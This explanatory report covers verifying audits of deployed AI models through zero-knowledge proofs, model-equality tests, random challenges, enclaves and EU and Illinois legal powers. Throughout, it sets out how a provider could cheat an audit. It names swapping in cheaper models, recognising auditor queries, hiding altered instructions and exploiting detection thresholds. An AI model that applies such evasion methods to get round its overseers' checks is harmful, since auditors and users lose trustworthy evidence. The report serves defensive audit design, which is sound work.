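Two systems published in November 2026 prove complete runs of models as large as some that companies use. FlashProve comes from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. Sable is Solberg's system from the company MoonMath.ai. The table compares both systems with South and colleagues' language model and with zkLLM, another system from 2024.

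| System | Model | Tokens in one run | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 parameters | One generated token | 2,781 s | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 16 billion active | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | No |

FlashProve's test model is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts that uses only some of its weights for each token. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the one previous proof of this model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve covers 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

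Solberg compares systems by the time they need per parameter and token. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on its 32.5-billion-parameter model, and FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter, compared with 30.2 picoseconds for zkLLM. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since zkLLM ran on an older GPU.

These rates make it possible to price the retailer's audit. Suppose the chatbot has 32.5 billion parameters and reads 1,000 tokens of standing instructions before each customer's message. If each of the 400 questions and its answer add another 250 tokens, the audit comes to 400 × 1,250 = 500,000 tokens. At Sable's fastest rate, proving all of them would take

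500,000 × 32.5 billion × 0.48 ÷ 10¹² ≈ 7,800 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours on one GPU. At its slowest rate, it would take about 3.4 hours. Solberg gives a rental price of $2.50 an hour for the GPU, so the proofs would cost between $5 and $9. Sable's tests used sequences of at least 4,096 tokens, and shorter ones would probably be less efficient, but even at several times the price the audit would be cheap. Earlier, testing a much smaller model by multi-party computation came out at more than five days for the same 400 questions.

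The auditor has little work to do. The audit would need 31 proofs if it were packed into batches of 16,384 tokens. The proofs would total nearly 8 GB, and one processor core could check them in about 15 minutes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a smaller proof of 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens, which takes about 17 seconds to check. The owner also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment lasts for roughly 16 million requests.

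Claims that proofs are impractical for large models are therefore out of date, including some made earlier in 2026. In March, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) called the overhead of cryptographic proofs prohibitive, giving the example of hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. In April, Bicakci called proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. Attestable, a start-up, reported in August that it could prove 53 tokens per second from a 31-billion-parameter model, although noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found nothing public that outsiders could rerun. Sable and FlashProve, which both come with code, show that such proofs are practical for large models.

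Proofs still take too much computation to attach to every reply a company sends. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce a proof as Solberg's own software takes to run the same model. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load tested. A retailer with millions of customers could not afford to multiply its computing bill by 50, so proposals for checking live replies usually rely on random samples. Proofs are more practical for audits, because an audit has a fixed number of questions and nobody is waiting for the answers. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from their own benchmarks that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand.

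### Which system an owner could use

Sable is cheap partly because it doesn't hide the weights. Each proof reveals small random pieces of an encoded copy of them, and anyone who collects half of the pieces can reconstruct the whole model. The code has about 4.2 million pieces in a typical column, and each proof reveals 153. After T proofs, a collector expects to hold a fraction

1 − e^(−153T/4,200,000)

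of the pieces, which reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs. The retailer's 31 proofs would expose about a tenth of one percent. That may sound tolerable, but the proofs also reveal some of the model's activations, and an owner would have to limit the number of proofs it ever gave out. Solberg recommends the present version only for models with public weights, and plans to add zero-knowledge later.

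FlashProve already hides the weights, so it is the better choice for a proprietary model. But its published tests used windows of 1,024 tokens, and each of the retailer's questions needs 1,250, including the standing instructions and the answer. By default, each proof also confirms only one token, the most likely one to follow the text, which is enough for multiple-choice tests with single-letter answers. For longer answers, FlashProve has an option that checks every token of a stored reply, but the standard is looser than requiring each token to be the most likely one.

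Sable confirms the whole reply, including where it stops. By contrast, according to Solberg, FlashProve would accept a reply that a retailer had cut off just before it became rude.

Sable and FlashProve also differ in how they handle sampling. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so an owner could run each question several times and submit the best answer. Sable derives the random choices from a number supplied by whoever requests the proof, and the proof fails if the owner used any others. FlashProve does not check sampling. An auditor using it could ask for the most likely token every time, but the answers might then differ from those customers get.

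### The proved model and the real one

Both systems prove the computations of a whole-number copy of the model. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, which carry a limited number of digits, so their results can vary slightly with the order of additions. A rounding difference can change one word of an answer, and every later word may then change too. Solberg therefore defines an exact whole-number version of each model and proves its computations instead.

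The copy isn't quite as good as the original. For the 32.5-billion-parameter model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. The copy's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. For two newer models, the copies' scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics were within 1.7 points of the originals'. The token chosen by FlashProve's copy differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

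These are average losses. As with the quantised model in the enclave prototype, the copy might lose more in some dialects than in others.

The retailer could avoid the problem by giving customers the whole-number version too. Solberg wrote software to serve it. With one user at a time, it was slightly faster than a common 8-bit version of the model, and with 32 users it generated text at 79% of that version's speed. But few owners would accept a less accurate product to make it easier to audit.

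Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, takes the opposite approach and checks the floating-point model itself. The owner commits to a record of the calculation and proves that randomly chosen steps are correct to within rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k random checks find at least one fault is

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

With the default settings, an owner can get just under half of the calculation wrong, or replace just under half of an answer's tokens, and still pass. Song justifies this by arguing that the likely form of cheating is swapping in a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the calculation wrong, so the checks catch it.

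That allowance seems far too generous for an audit. Replacing 30 tokens of a 100-token reply could turn a refusal into an apology and a refund. With a 10% limit, proving would take about 6.6 times as much computation, and an owner could still change nine tokens. Song acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover small changes to a reply. An auditor who wants to know exactly what the model wrote would do better with a whole-number copy of the model and a separate test of how closely the copy matches the original.

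### Proofs compared with enclaves

An enclave is much cheaper than a proof. Solberg's software would take three to five minutes to run the 500,000 tokens without a proof, and an enclave would add only minutes to that, even at the worst GPU slowdown measured so far. But the enclave saves only a few dollars, which hardly matters for an audit that takes staff days to organise, so the auditor should choose according to what it needs to protect.

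A zero-knowledge proof protects the score better than an enclave does. The retailer could generate the proof on its own server, and physical access to the machine wouldn't help it cheat. With an enclave, the same access could let the retailer extract a signing key and sign a false result. Anyone can check a proof years later without needing to know whether a particular chip had been compromised at the time. Song adds that enclave methods work only on certain GPUs and not on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

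Anyone who verifies a proof still has to trust the checking software. FlashProve's developers wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only statements their security theorem covers. A faster C++ checker agreed with it on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that makes the proofs hasn't been verified in this way. A bug in it couldn't make a sound checker accept a false proof, but it could leak the model's weights.

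An enclave protects the auditor's questions better than a proof does, because with a proof the owner has to read the questions to run the model on them. *NanoZK* can hide the input from the person who checks the proof, but it states that the provider still sees it. With this feature, an auditor could publish a checkable score without revealing its questions to the public or rival companies.

The two methods could also be combined. If the retailer made its proofs inside an enclave on a neutral company's machine, someone who broke the enclave's security could steal the questions but could not forge the score. The machine would need a lot of memory, since FlashProve uses about 290 GB in addition to the GPU's own memory.

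### Questions the owner has seen, and other gaps

Committing to the weights before the auditor reveals the questions stops the owner from training on them for that audit. The owner could still train on them before the next audit, so a careful auditor would write new questions each time. The commitment also doesn't help if the questions leaked before the owner made it.

An owner might also commit to several models and publish the proof for whichever scored best. The auditor can prevent this by accepting only one commitment before the test. Missing proofs are harder to judge. An honest owner sometimes can't produce a proof, because the whole-number version of a model is undefined for inputs that push a value out of range. When the weights are secret, the auditor can't distinguish this from an owner withholding a bad answer. Counting every missing proof as a failure would penalize an honest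 owner for a few such inputs, but it would remove the incentive to withhold answers.

A retailer could add a line to the chatbot's standing instructions telling it to be especially patient with unusual spelling, run the audit, and then delete the line. The proof would still be valid because the committed weights did produce those answers. Sable requires the checker to see the full text the model read, so the auditor would notice the line, but the retailer would also have to reveal the rest of its instructions. Song's design lets the owner commit to hidden instructions along with the weights, so a later change would be detectable. Neither method covers a separate filter that rewrites the chatbot's answers before customers see them, unless the owner also commits to that filter and proves its computation.

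A proof cannot make a bad test informative. If the auditor had used the paired tweets in which the African American English versions contained more swearing, the retailer could have proved that the resulting gap was calculated correctly, but the gap would still have partly measured the chatbot's reaction to swearing. Someone has to examine the questions to find such a fault. The owner has already seen them by the end of the audit, so the auditor loses little by publishing them with the proofs.

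## Checking that users get the model that was audited

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the retailer's committed weights produced the answers to the auditor's 400 questions, but it doesn't stop the retailer from using different weights for customers. The retailer could pass the dialect audit with a good model and move its customers to a cheaper one the next day. It could also keep the same chatbot but recognise the auditor and give it better answers than customers get.

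A provider may swap models without malicious intent. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a smaller or quantised model costs less to run, and that a busy service may send some requests to whichever model has spare capacity. South and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a company fine-tunes a model for safety, reports the safety results, and then serves the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better. They call this a "Volkswagen scenario", although Volkswagen cheated differently, by using software that recognised when a car was being tested.

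### Comparing answers with a reference

An auditor can check for a swapped model by comparing the API's answers with those from a trusted copy of the audited model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) give both the same prompts several times at the same settings. They repeat each prompt because a chatbot rarely words an answer the same way twice, and the auditor needs to know how much its answers normally vary.

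The test scores the similarity of two answers, k, by counting the positions where they have the same token. If y and y′ are answers to one prompt from the trusted copy, and z and z′ are answers from the API, the test estimates

D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E is the average over many pairs. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 12, then D = 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, D is 6, which suggests that the models differ. To find out whether 6 could be luck, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two piles many times and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that large, the auditor concludes that the piles came from different models.

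With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of attempts. It detected complete swaps between different models every time, except within Meta's Llama family, where it distinguished the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version 75% of the time. It detected fine-tuning more often than not, even when the model had been trained for only one pass through 1,000 examples of code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much worse at detecting weights rounded from 32 bits to 16, but few users would call that a different model.

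In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than $1 per test, and 11 failed. Perplexity failed with all four models. Its version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Together.ai passed every test although it had disclosed using quantisation, so either it had not quantised these models much or the test missed the quantisation. One of the paper's authors co-founded Together.ai, but according to the paper, the company did not see the results before publication.

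A failed test shows that the text differs, and the cause may be an unusual setting or a bug. A failure is harder to excuse when the seller is reselling a proprietary model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to these "shadow APIs" and finds that answers to science and mathematics questions from one seller's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were both distinguishable from those of the official models. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

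The retailer's auditor has no trusted copy of the chatbot to compare with the public one, but Gao and colleagues note that the same API at an earlier date can serve as the reference. The auditor could therefore record repeated answers to some everyday prompts during the audit, then put the same prompts to the public chatbot every month and compare the answers. This would reveal many changes without access to the weights. Because it would not show whether the chatbot had become worse for any group, the auditor should repeat the dialect test if the comparison detects a change.

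### When the owner swaps only some replies

A cautious owner could send most requests to the audited model and the rest to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tested this by mixing answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit copies of them. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, Gao's test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is the same as its false-alarm rate. Cai and colleagues also found that the test usually missed 8-bit copies of smaller models, even when the copies supplied every answer. Gao and colleagues reported much better results, but their median also covers 4-bit and watermarked models, which are probably easier to detect.

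Other simple checks did no better at detecting quantisation. Classifiers that can tell one company's model from another's about 98% of the time were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, at telling a model from its 8-bit copy. Benchmark scores barely changed when the model was quantised. Asking the chatbot what it is doesn't help, because it can seldom report its own size or precision correctly, and the owner can instruct it to give another model's name.

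Gao's test is weak against mixing because it averages over all the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. Their method needs that model's weights. For each token t of a reply, the auditor uses the weights to calculate the surprise s_t (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token), the surprise H_t that it should expect on average, and the variance σ_t². The score for the whole reply is

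z = Σ(s_t − H_t) ÷ √(Σσ_t²).

Replies from the audited model should mostly score near zero, and very few should score above 3. Honest services also run models at different temperatures, which shifts every score, so the auditor first finds the temperature that centres the scores. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit. For a batch of 200 replies, the limit is between five and eight, depending on the model and settings. If the owner has replaced 10% of the replies with another model's, about 20 come from that model, and only some of those need to score above 3 to exceed the limit.

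Mei and colleagues, of TokenRhythm Technologies, tested the method on mixtures of real replies. The table shows the chance of catching a swap by sending 200 ordinary requests to a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model used for the swapped replies | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another company's model) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (a related mixture of experts) | 74% | 100% | 100% |
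| Qwen3.8-Flash (a smaller relative) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (the previous release), from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same model on two hosts, so the host's settings seem to matter as much as the model does. The method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on any of 26 honest services, and 200 requests cost under 16 cents. But Mei and colleagues count 8-bit weights as a legitimate way to run a model, so the test is designed to ignore that kind of swap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test that also estimates what share of replies came from another model, which would help an auditor tell whether a provider switched models briefly because of overload or does so as a policy.

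### Token probabilities and shared seeds

Token probabilities give much stronger evidence than text because they change with almost any change to the weights. Cai and colleagues consider them the best software check, but using them requires a reference copy of the model and an API that returns the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic's returned none. An owner under suspicion could also turn the feature off.

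Even when an owner runs the audited model, repeated replies don't always match exactly, because of the rounding differences described earlier. *MarginGate* (2026) finds that changing the batch size, the number of requests a GPU handles together, altered 0.3% to 0.6% of tokens in two Llama models. At those rates, about a quarter to just under half of 100-token replies would contain at least one change. An auditor who expected a rerun to produce the same words would therefore wrongly accuse many honest owners.

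*DiFR* (2025) allows for this noise. The owner and the auditor agree on the random seed used to choose each token. With the seed fixed, the audited model's output is almost fully determined, except where rounding could tip a near-tie between tokens. The auditor runs the reply through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token departs from the one the copy would have chosen. The method separates 4-bit quantised models from unaltered ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens and requires no extra computation from the provider.

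A trusted copy is again hard to provide when the model is proprietary. The owner could load the audited weights into a secure enclave, where the auditor could use them to check the replies customers receive without seeing the weights. This would take much less computation than proving each reply, and an owner who already runs audits in an enclave would have most of the equipment. The retailer would have to record the random seed for every reply. Customers or the auditor would have to choose the seeds, because an owner who chose them could try several and keep the reply it preferred.

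### Challenging past replies

Proving which model produced each reply takes too much computation, but an owner has a reason to be honest about every reply if it might later have to provide a proof. South and colleagues suggest that the owner answer customers immediately and save each input, the reply and a hash of the model's weights. An auditor or customer can later choose a reply and challenge the owner to prove that the weights with that hash can produce it from the saved input.

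If a fraction p of replies came from another model and the auditor challenges k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one swapped reply is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 5%, 59 challenges give a 95% chance of catching the owner. The same chance takes 299 challenges at p = 1% and 14 at p = 20%. At the speed of Sable, the fastest of the proof systems described earlier, the retailer could prove 59 replies of 1,250 tokens each, including the standing instructions, in 20 to 30 minutes on one GPU.

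The formula assumes that every swapped reply fails its challenge, which may not be true. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof shows only that the committed model could have produced the reply, not that it did. A cheap model and an expensive one will often give the same short answer, such as "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday". If half of the swapped replies would pass, a 5% swap is as hard to detect as a 2.5% swap, and 59 challenges catch it only 78% of the time. However, a customer loses little when a cheap model gives the same answer as the audited one. For longer replies, the proof must also fix the random choices, as Sable's does.

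An auditor looking for discrimination should also draw a separate sample of replies from each group of customers, because a sample spread over all customers can miss a swap that affects only a small group. Suppose the retailer has 50,000 customers and uses the cheap model only for the 200 who write in Jamaican English. If everyone writes equally often, the swap affects 0.4% of replies, and 59 challenges spread over all customers would catch it only 21% of the time. Using all 59 challenges within the group would almost certainly expose it. The auditor should take the replies from customers' own copies or from a log that the retailer committed to at the time.

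South and colleagues discuss who should pay for challenges. Users could pay and collect a reward when the owner fails. If a challenge costs c and a fraction p of replies would fail, a reward of c/p covers the cost on average. But an honest owner never fails, so its users would pay for challenges and get nothing back. A regulator could instead require the owner to prove a fixed number of replies each month. The Attestable Audits design avoids sampling by serving the audited model from an enclave and signing every reply. Cai and colleagues' measurements suggest this need not be slow. Running an 8-billion-parameter model in an enclave on an H100 GPU cut throughput by 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at a time.

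### Can better questions make a swap harmless?

If the auditor chose its questions well enough, perhaps any model that gave the same answers would have to be about as fair, and a later swap wouldn't matter. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit with this property manipulation-proof. They study a company whose model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as a lender's. The company answers truthfully during the audit and may then change to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The auditor knows the type of model but not the model itself. If S is the set of questions, h* the audited model and H(h*, S) the set of models of that type that agree with it on S, then the auditor's estimate m of the gap between groups is manipulation-proof to within ε if

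|μ(h) − m| ≤ ε for every h in H(h*, S),

where μ(h) is the gap that model h produces.

Random questions can measure today's gap accurately and still fail this test. Suppose one group has 800 possible applications and the auditor asks about 400 of them. If the lender's type of model is flexible enough to treat each application separately, the lender can later accept or reject all of the other 400, so the group's acceptance rate can fall anywhere in a range 50 percentage points wide. A less flexible type of model leaves the lender less room. For example, if the model adds two numbers and compares the total with a threshold, a few answers near the threshold almost determine the rest.

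Yan and Zhang find the best way to choose questions one at a time, but computing those choices takes too much computation. Their practical version requires the auditor to repeatedly train models of the same type as the company's, which would not be feasible for a large language model.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that for a flexible enough model the effort would be wasted anyway. Suppose the company's type of model can give any pattern of answers whatever. If the auditor has asked about a share s₁ of all the possible inputs from one group and s₀ from the other, the gap after a swap can lie anywhere in a range of width

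2 − (s₁ + s₀).

The gap runs from −1 to 1, so a width of 2 means the audit has ruled nothing out. Querying 10% of the inputs in each group leaves a width of 1.8. The width depends only on the number of queries in each group, so no method of choosing them can beat picking them at random. The paper extends the result to models that can memorise any training set of moderate size and still make accurate predictions elsewhere. In experiments on three tabular datasets about people, more flexible types of model generally left more room for manipulation.

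The paper concludes that large models in production can't be audited more efficiently than by random sampling. This goes a little beyond the paper's theorem, which covers only yes-or-no classifiers with a finite list of inputs, but a chatbot is surely no easier to audit. Customers can write an unlimited number of messages, so 400 questions cover practically none of them and guarantee nothing about a different model.

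The theorem assumes that the owner is free to change the model, and it does not show that random questions are bad at measuring the present gap. If the retailer has committed to its weights and has to answer random challenges, only one model remains in H(h*, S) and the problem largely disappears. A commitment and 59 challenges protect against this kind of cheating better than any number of carefully chosen questions.

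### The same weights can behave differently

Besides its weights, a chatbot has standing instructions, filters that block or rewrite messages, tools such as a search of the retailer's orders, and sometimes a router that selects which of several models answers. Changing any of these can create a dialect gap even if the weights stay the same. A filter might wrongly flag dialect words as abuse, or the order search might fail on an unusual spelling of a product name, leaving even a fair model without the information it needs to answer.

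Auditing each model separately can miss a disparity caused by the router, which chooses the model that answers each message. Suppose the retailer has committed to a small model and a large one, and its router sends messages that look simple to the small model and the rest to the large one. If the router tends to judge messages in Jamaican English as simple, customers who write in it will mostly get the small model. Each model could still pass a dialect audit separately, and every reply could pass a challenge, because one of the committed models wrote it.

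A statistical test on a model's text can detect a change made outside the weights but can't identify it. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, one service that openly added its own standing instructions to an otherwise standard model was flagged in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% with long ones. Honest services also change how a model picks its words. One model's developer penalised repeated words on its own service, and the test wrongly flagged that service 27% of the time until the researchers added such penalties to the list of acceptable settings. A proof about the weights would pass in all these cases, but it would also pass if the added instructions told the chatbot to give curt replies.

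The auditor could ask the retailer to commit to the whole configuration, including the instructions, the filter, the router and the temperature, and to publish a new commitment whenever any part changes. Retailers adjust their instructions often, so the auditor would need a rule about which changes call for a new audit. The auditor should also run the dialect test through the website that customers use, because that is the only place where all the parts work together.

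### Owners that recognise the auditor

Everything so far assumes that the auditor sees what customers see, but an official audit often can't count on that. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, write that regulators currently have to notify a company before they audit it, which gives the company time to prepare special answers. They also mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook, where critics later found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the research than before it. Such a difference means that the results may not describe what users normally see, though it doesn't show an intention to deceive.

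Asking the system to explain its decisions is a weak defence. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer, who can turn someone away because of their race and blame their shoes. They prove that a service can always invent a reason that fits its decision and hides the discriminatory one. The proof covers only a single explanation given to one user. If several rejected people compared their explanations, they might find that others wearing the same shoes had been let in, so an auditor who collects many explanations has a better chance of catching a lie. A chatbot's reason for refusing a refund is weak evidence unless the auditor can check it against other customers' cases.

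Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study what an auditor can do with its own set of cases whose correct answers are known. They assume the worst case, in which the company receives all the questions at once and knows they come from the auditor. If the company changes some answers to close a gap between groups, it will often make more mistakes, so the auditor can treat an unusually high error rate as a sign of cheating.

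The correct answers have to come from a private source, because a company that knows what the auditor will consider plausible can always choose answers that are both plausible and fair, if any exist. Public benchmarks are therefore useless for this purpose. Private data helps, but in experiments with American census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could still hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of questions to 5,000 removed the room for cheating in only one of the four cases shown, deciding whether a celebrity was smiling. In the others, honest models made enough mistakes that false answers could pass as ordinary errors.

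The method is particularly weak for the dialect audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation. This is the case when an auditor sends the same complaint in two dialects, since both versions deserve the same answer. A retailer that manipulates the audit by improving its answers to the Jamaican English versions makes fewer mistakes, so its chatbot looks excellent to the auditor. To detect the manipulation, the auditor needs to know how the chatbot treats people who are not auditors.

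### Hiding the audit in ordinary traffic

The planted questions described earlier supply some of that knowledge, because the auditor already has the chatbot's ordinary answers to them. The 2026 experiments by Godinot and colleagues show that such questions catch more cheating when the auditor also hides its selection in a larger pool. In one experiment, an owner tries to hide half of a 16-point gap between racial groups in predictions of reoffending. The owner alters 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 in the larger pool. With 50 planted questions, the auditor has a 68% chance of catching the owner in the ordinary audit and a 90% chance with the larger pool.

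The improvement depends on the researchers' assumption that a cheating owner wants a wide safety margin and so alters 156 answers, enough to remove the whole gap. An owner willing to fail the audit about half the time could alter only 78, the same share of the pool as 39 was in the smaller audit, and the chance of detection would fall back to 68%. Heavy penalties for failure would discourage this. In either case, cheating remains hard to detect when one group is small. For a hate-speech filter with a gap between languages, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, 50 planted questions caught the owner less than 3% of the time.

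The owner also knows the pool of 2,778 questions. It can't tell which ones matter, but it can distinguish them all from customers' messages and treat them differently. Only questions that look like ordinary use avoid this. This is a weakness of Gao's test, because few customers send the same message 10 times. Cai and colleagues describe how an owner could recognise well-known test questions, or close rewordings of them, and send only those to the good model. Mei and colleagues' method is harder to spot because it needs only one reply to each prompt and can use everyday prompts. An auditor could spread its messages over several weeks and many ordinary accounts, with typical shopping questions in between.

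Customers can also supply independent data by giving the auditor copies of their conversations. The retailer shouldn't choose which customers do this. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company that picks the audit sample can make it look representative and fair even when the full data is neither. The paper recommends that auditors draw the sample themselves, and finds that the most effective protection is a large sample, because distortion is easier to detect in one.

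With both kinds of evidence, the auditor can compare the official audit with the undercover results. Suppose 70% of the chatbot's answers are satisfactory in the official audit, but only 60% are satisfactory when ordinary accounts ask similar questions. With 400 answers of each kind, the auditor would detect a true difference of that size about 85% of the time. If the retailer had improved the official answers by only two points, the auditor would need roughly 8,400 answers of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few auditors could send that many messages undercover, but the retailer's own logs would contain enough conversations. The auditor could use those logs if the retailer had committed to them before it knew what the auditor would ask.

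## What the law lets auditors demand and owners withhold

The retailer can stop an auditor from checking the official audit against its chat logs by withholding the logs. Every method described so far also depends on the company's cooperation, because someone there has to load the weights into the enclave, run the auditor's code or publish the commitment. LinkedIn, Dailymotion and Google DeepMind all volunteered for their trials.

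Public evaluators often depend on goodwill too. In a written answer of December 2026, printed in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a British minister said that the AI Security Institute "maintains strong relationships" with developers and tests the most capable models before release, but mentioned no legal power to do so. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot in early 2026 on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the terms included a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without the public knowing.

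A few laws now oblige companies to open their systems. Each covers only certain companies and certain questions.

### Platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission and the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, can demand any data they need to check that a platform obeys the Act, and can make the platform explain how its algorithms work.

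Researchers can also get private data, but they have to apply to the coordinator, who vets them and then sends the platform a formal request. They must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, so a commercial audit firm would not qualify. They must also disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can keep the data secure. The research must concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as a threat to fundamental rights, or the platform's efforts to reduce one.

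If the retailer's website also hosts other sellers and is large enough, a university team could probably use Article 40 to request the chat logs, since discrimination is among the risks the Act lists. A retailer that sells only its own goods is not a platform under the Act, so the team would have no right to request its logs under Article 40.

A platform that receives a request has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It can't refuse simply by citing a trade secret. On either ground, it must propose another way of meeting the request, which may change how researchers see the data, and the coordinator decides.

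The Commission's detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Their examples of data that researchers might request include the posts that individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of experiments on new features. TikTok's research environment leaves out this kind of data.

The coordinator also decides how researchers get access. For less sensitive data, the platform may send a copy. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment. EU law defines this as an environment whose operator can "determine and supervise all data processing actions", whereas a secure enclave, despite the similar name, is meant to stop the operator from watching. A platform that ran the environment itself could therefore read all of the researchers' code and still comply with the law. If the audit's method has to stay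 private, a university or statistics office would be a better operator.

A separate rule in Article 40 requires platforms to let eligible researchers use data that is already public, without going through the full vetting procedure. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including a breach of this rule. X's terms of service had forbidden eligible researchers to scrape public data, or copy it automatically from web pages.

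### Testing models under the EU's AI Act

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test general-purpose AI models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks. It can do so if the documents a provider has supplied don't show whether the provider is obeying the Act. It can also investigate the most powerful models for risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, as Bucknall and colleagues noted.

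Article 92 lets the Commission request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover activations or a test in an enclave, although it mentions neither. The Commission has to state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline in the request. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for refusing access.

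The Commission and its experts must keep trade secrets confidential. Article 92 does not similarly protect the evaluator's questions, so an owner could log a test sent through its ordinary API. Such a protection would fit naturally in the implementing rules on the practical arrangements for evaluations, which Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt.

This power would be of limited use in the dialect audit. If the retailer rents its model, the Commission could test that model, but Article 92 doesn't cover the retailer's standing instructions, filters or chat logs. An outside auditor can't invoke Article 92.

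The Act entitles national authorities to the training and test data of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, and expressly mentions remote access through an API. Authorities can see source code only if it is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient. A shopping chatbot is not normally high-risk, so the lender in the earlier examples faces much more scrutiny than the retailer.

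### Compulsory audits in Illinois and voluntary ones in Washington

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. The law, SB 315, had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that AI companies supported it. California and New York have similar AI safety laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

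From 2028, Illinois will require a developer of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks the developer's compliance and internal controls, and must have technical expertise in AI safety. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

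According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law entitles the auditor to all materials that are "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. Auditors and developers could disagree about what is necessary. For example, an auditor might think it needs to query a model to find out whether its safeguards work as the developer's safety framework describes, while the developer might consider its own test records sufficient. The auditor must also follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, which could limit where and how the auditor works.

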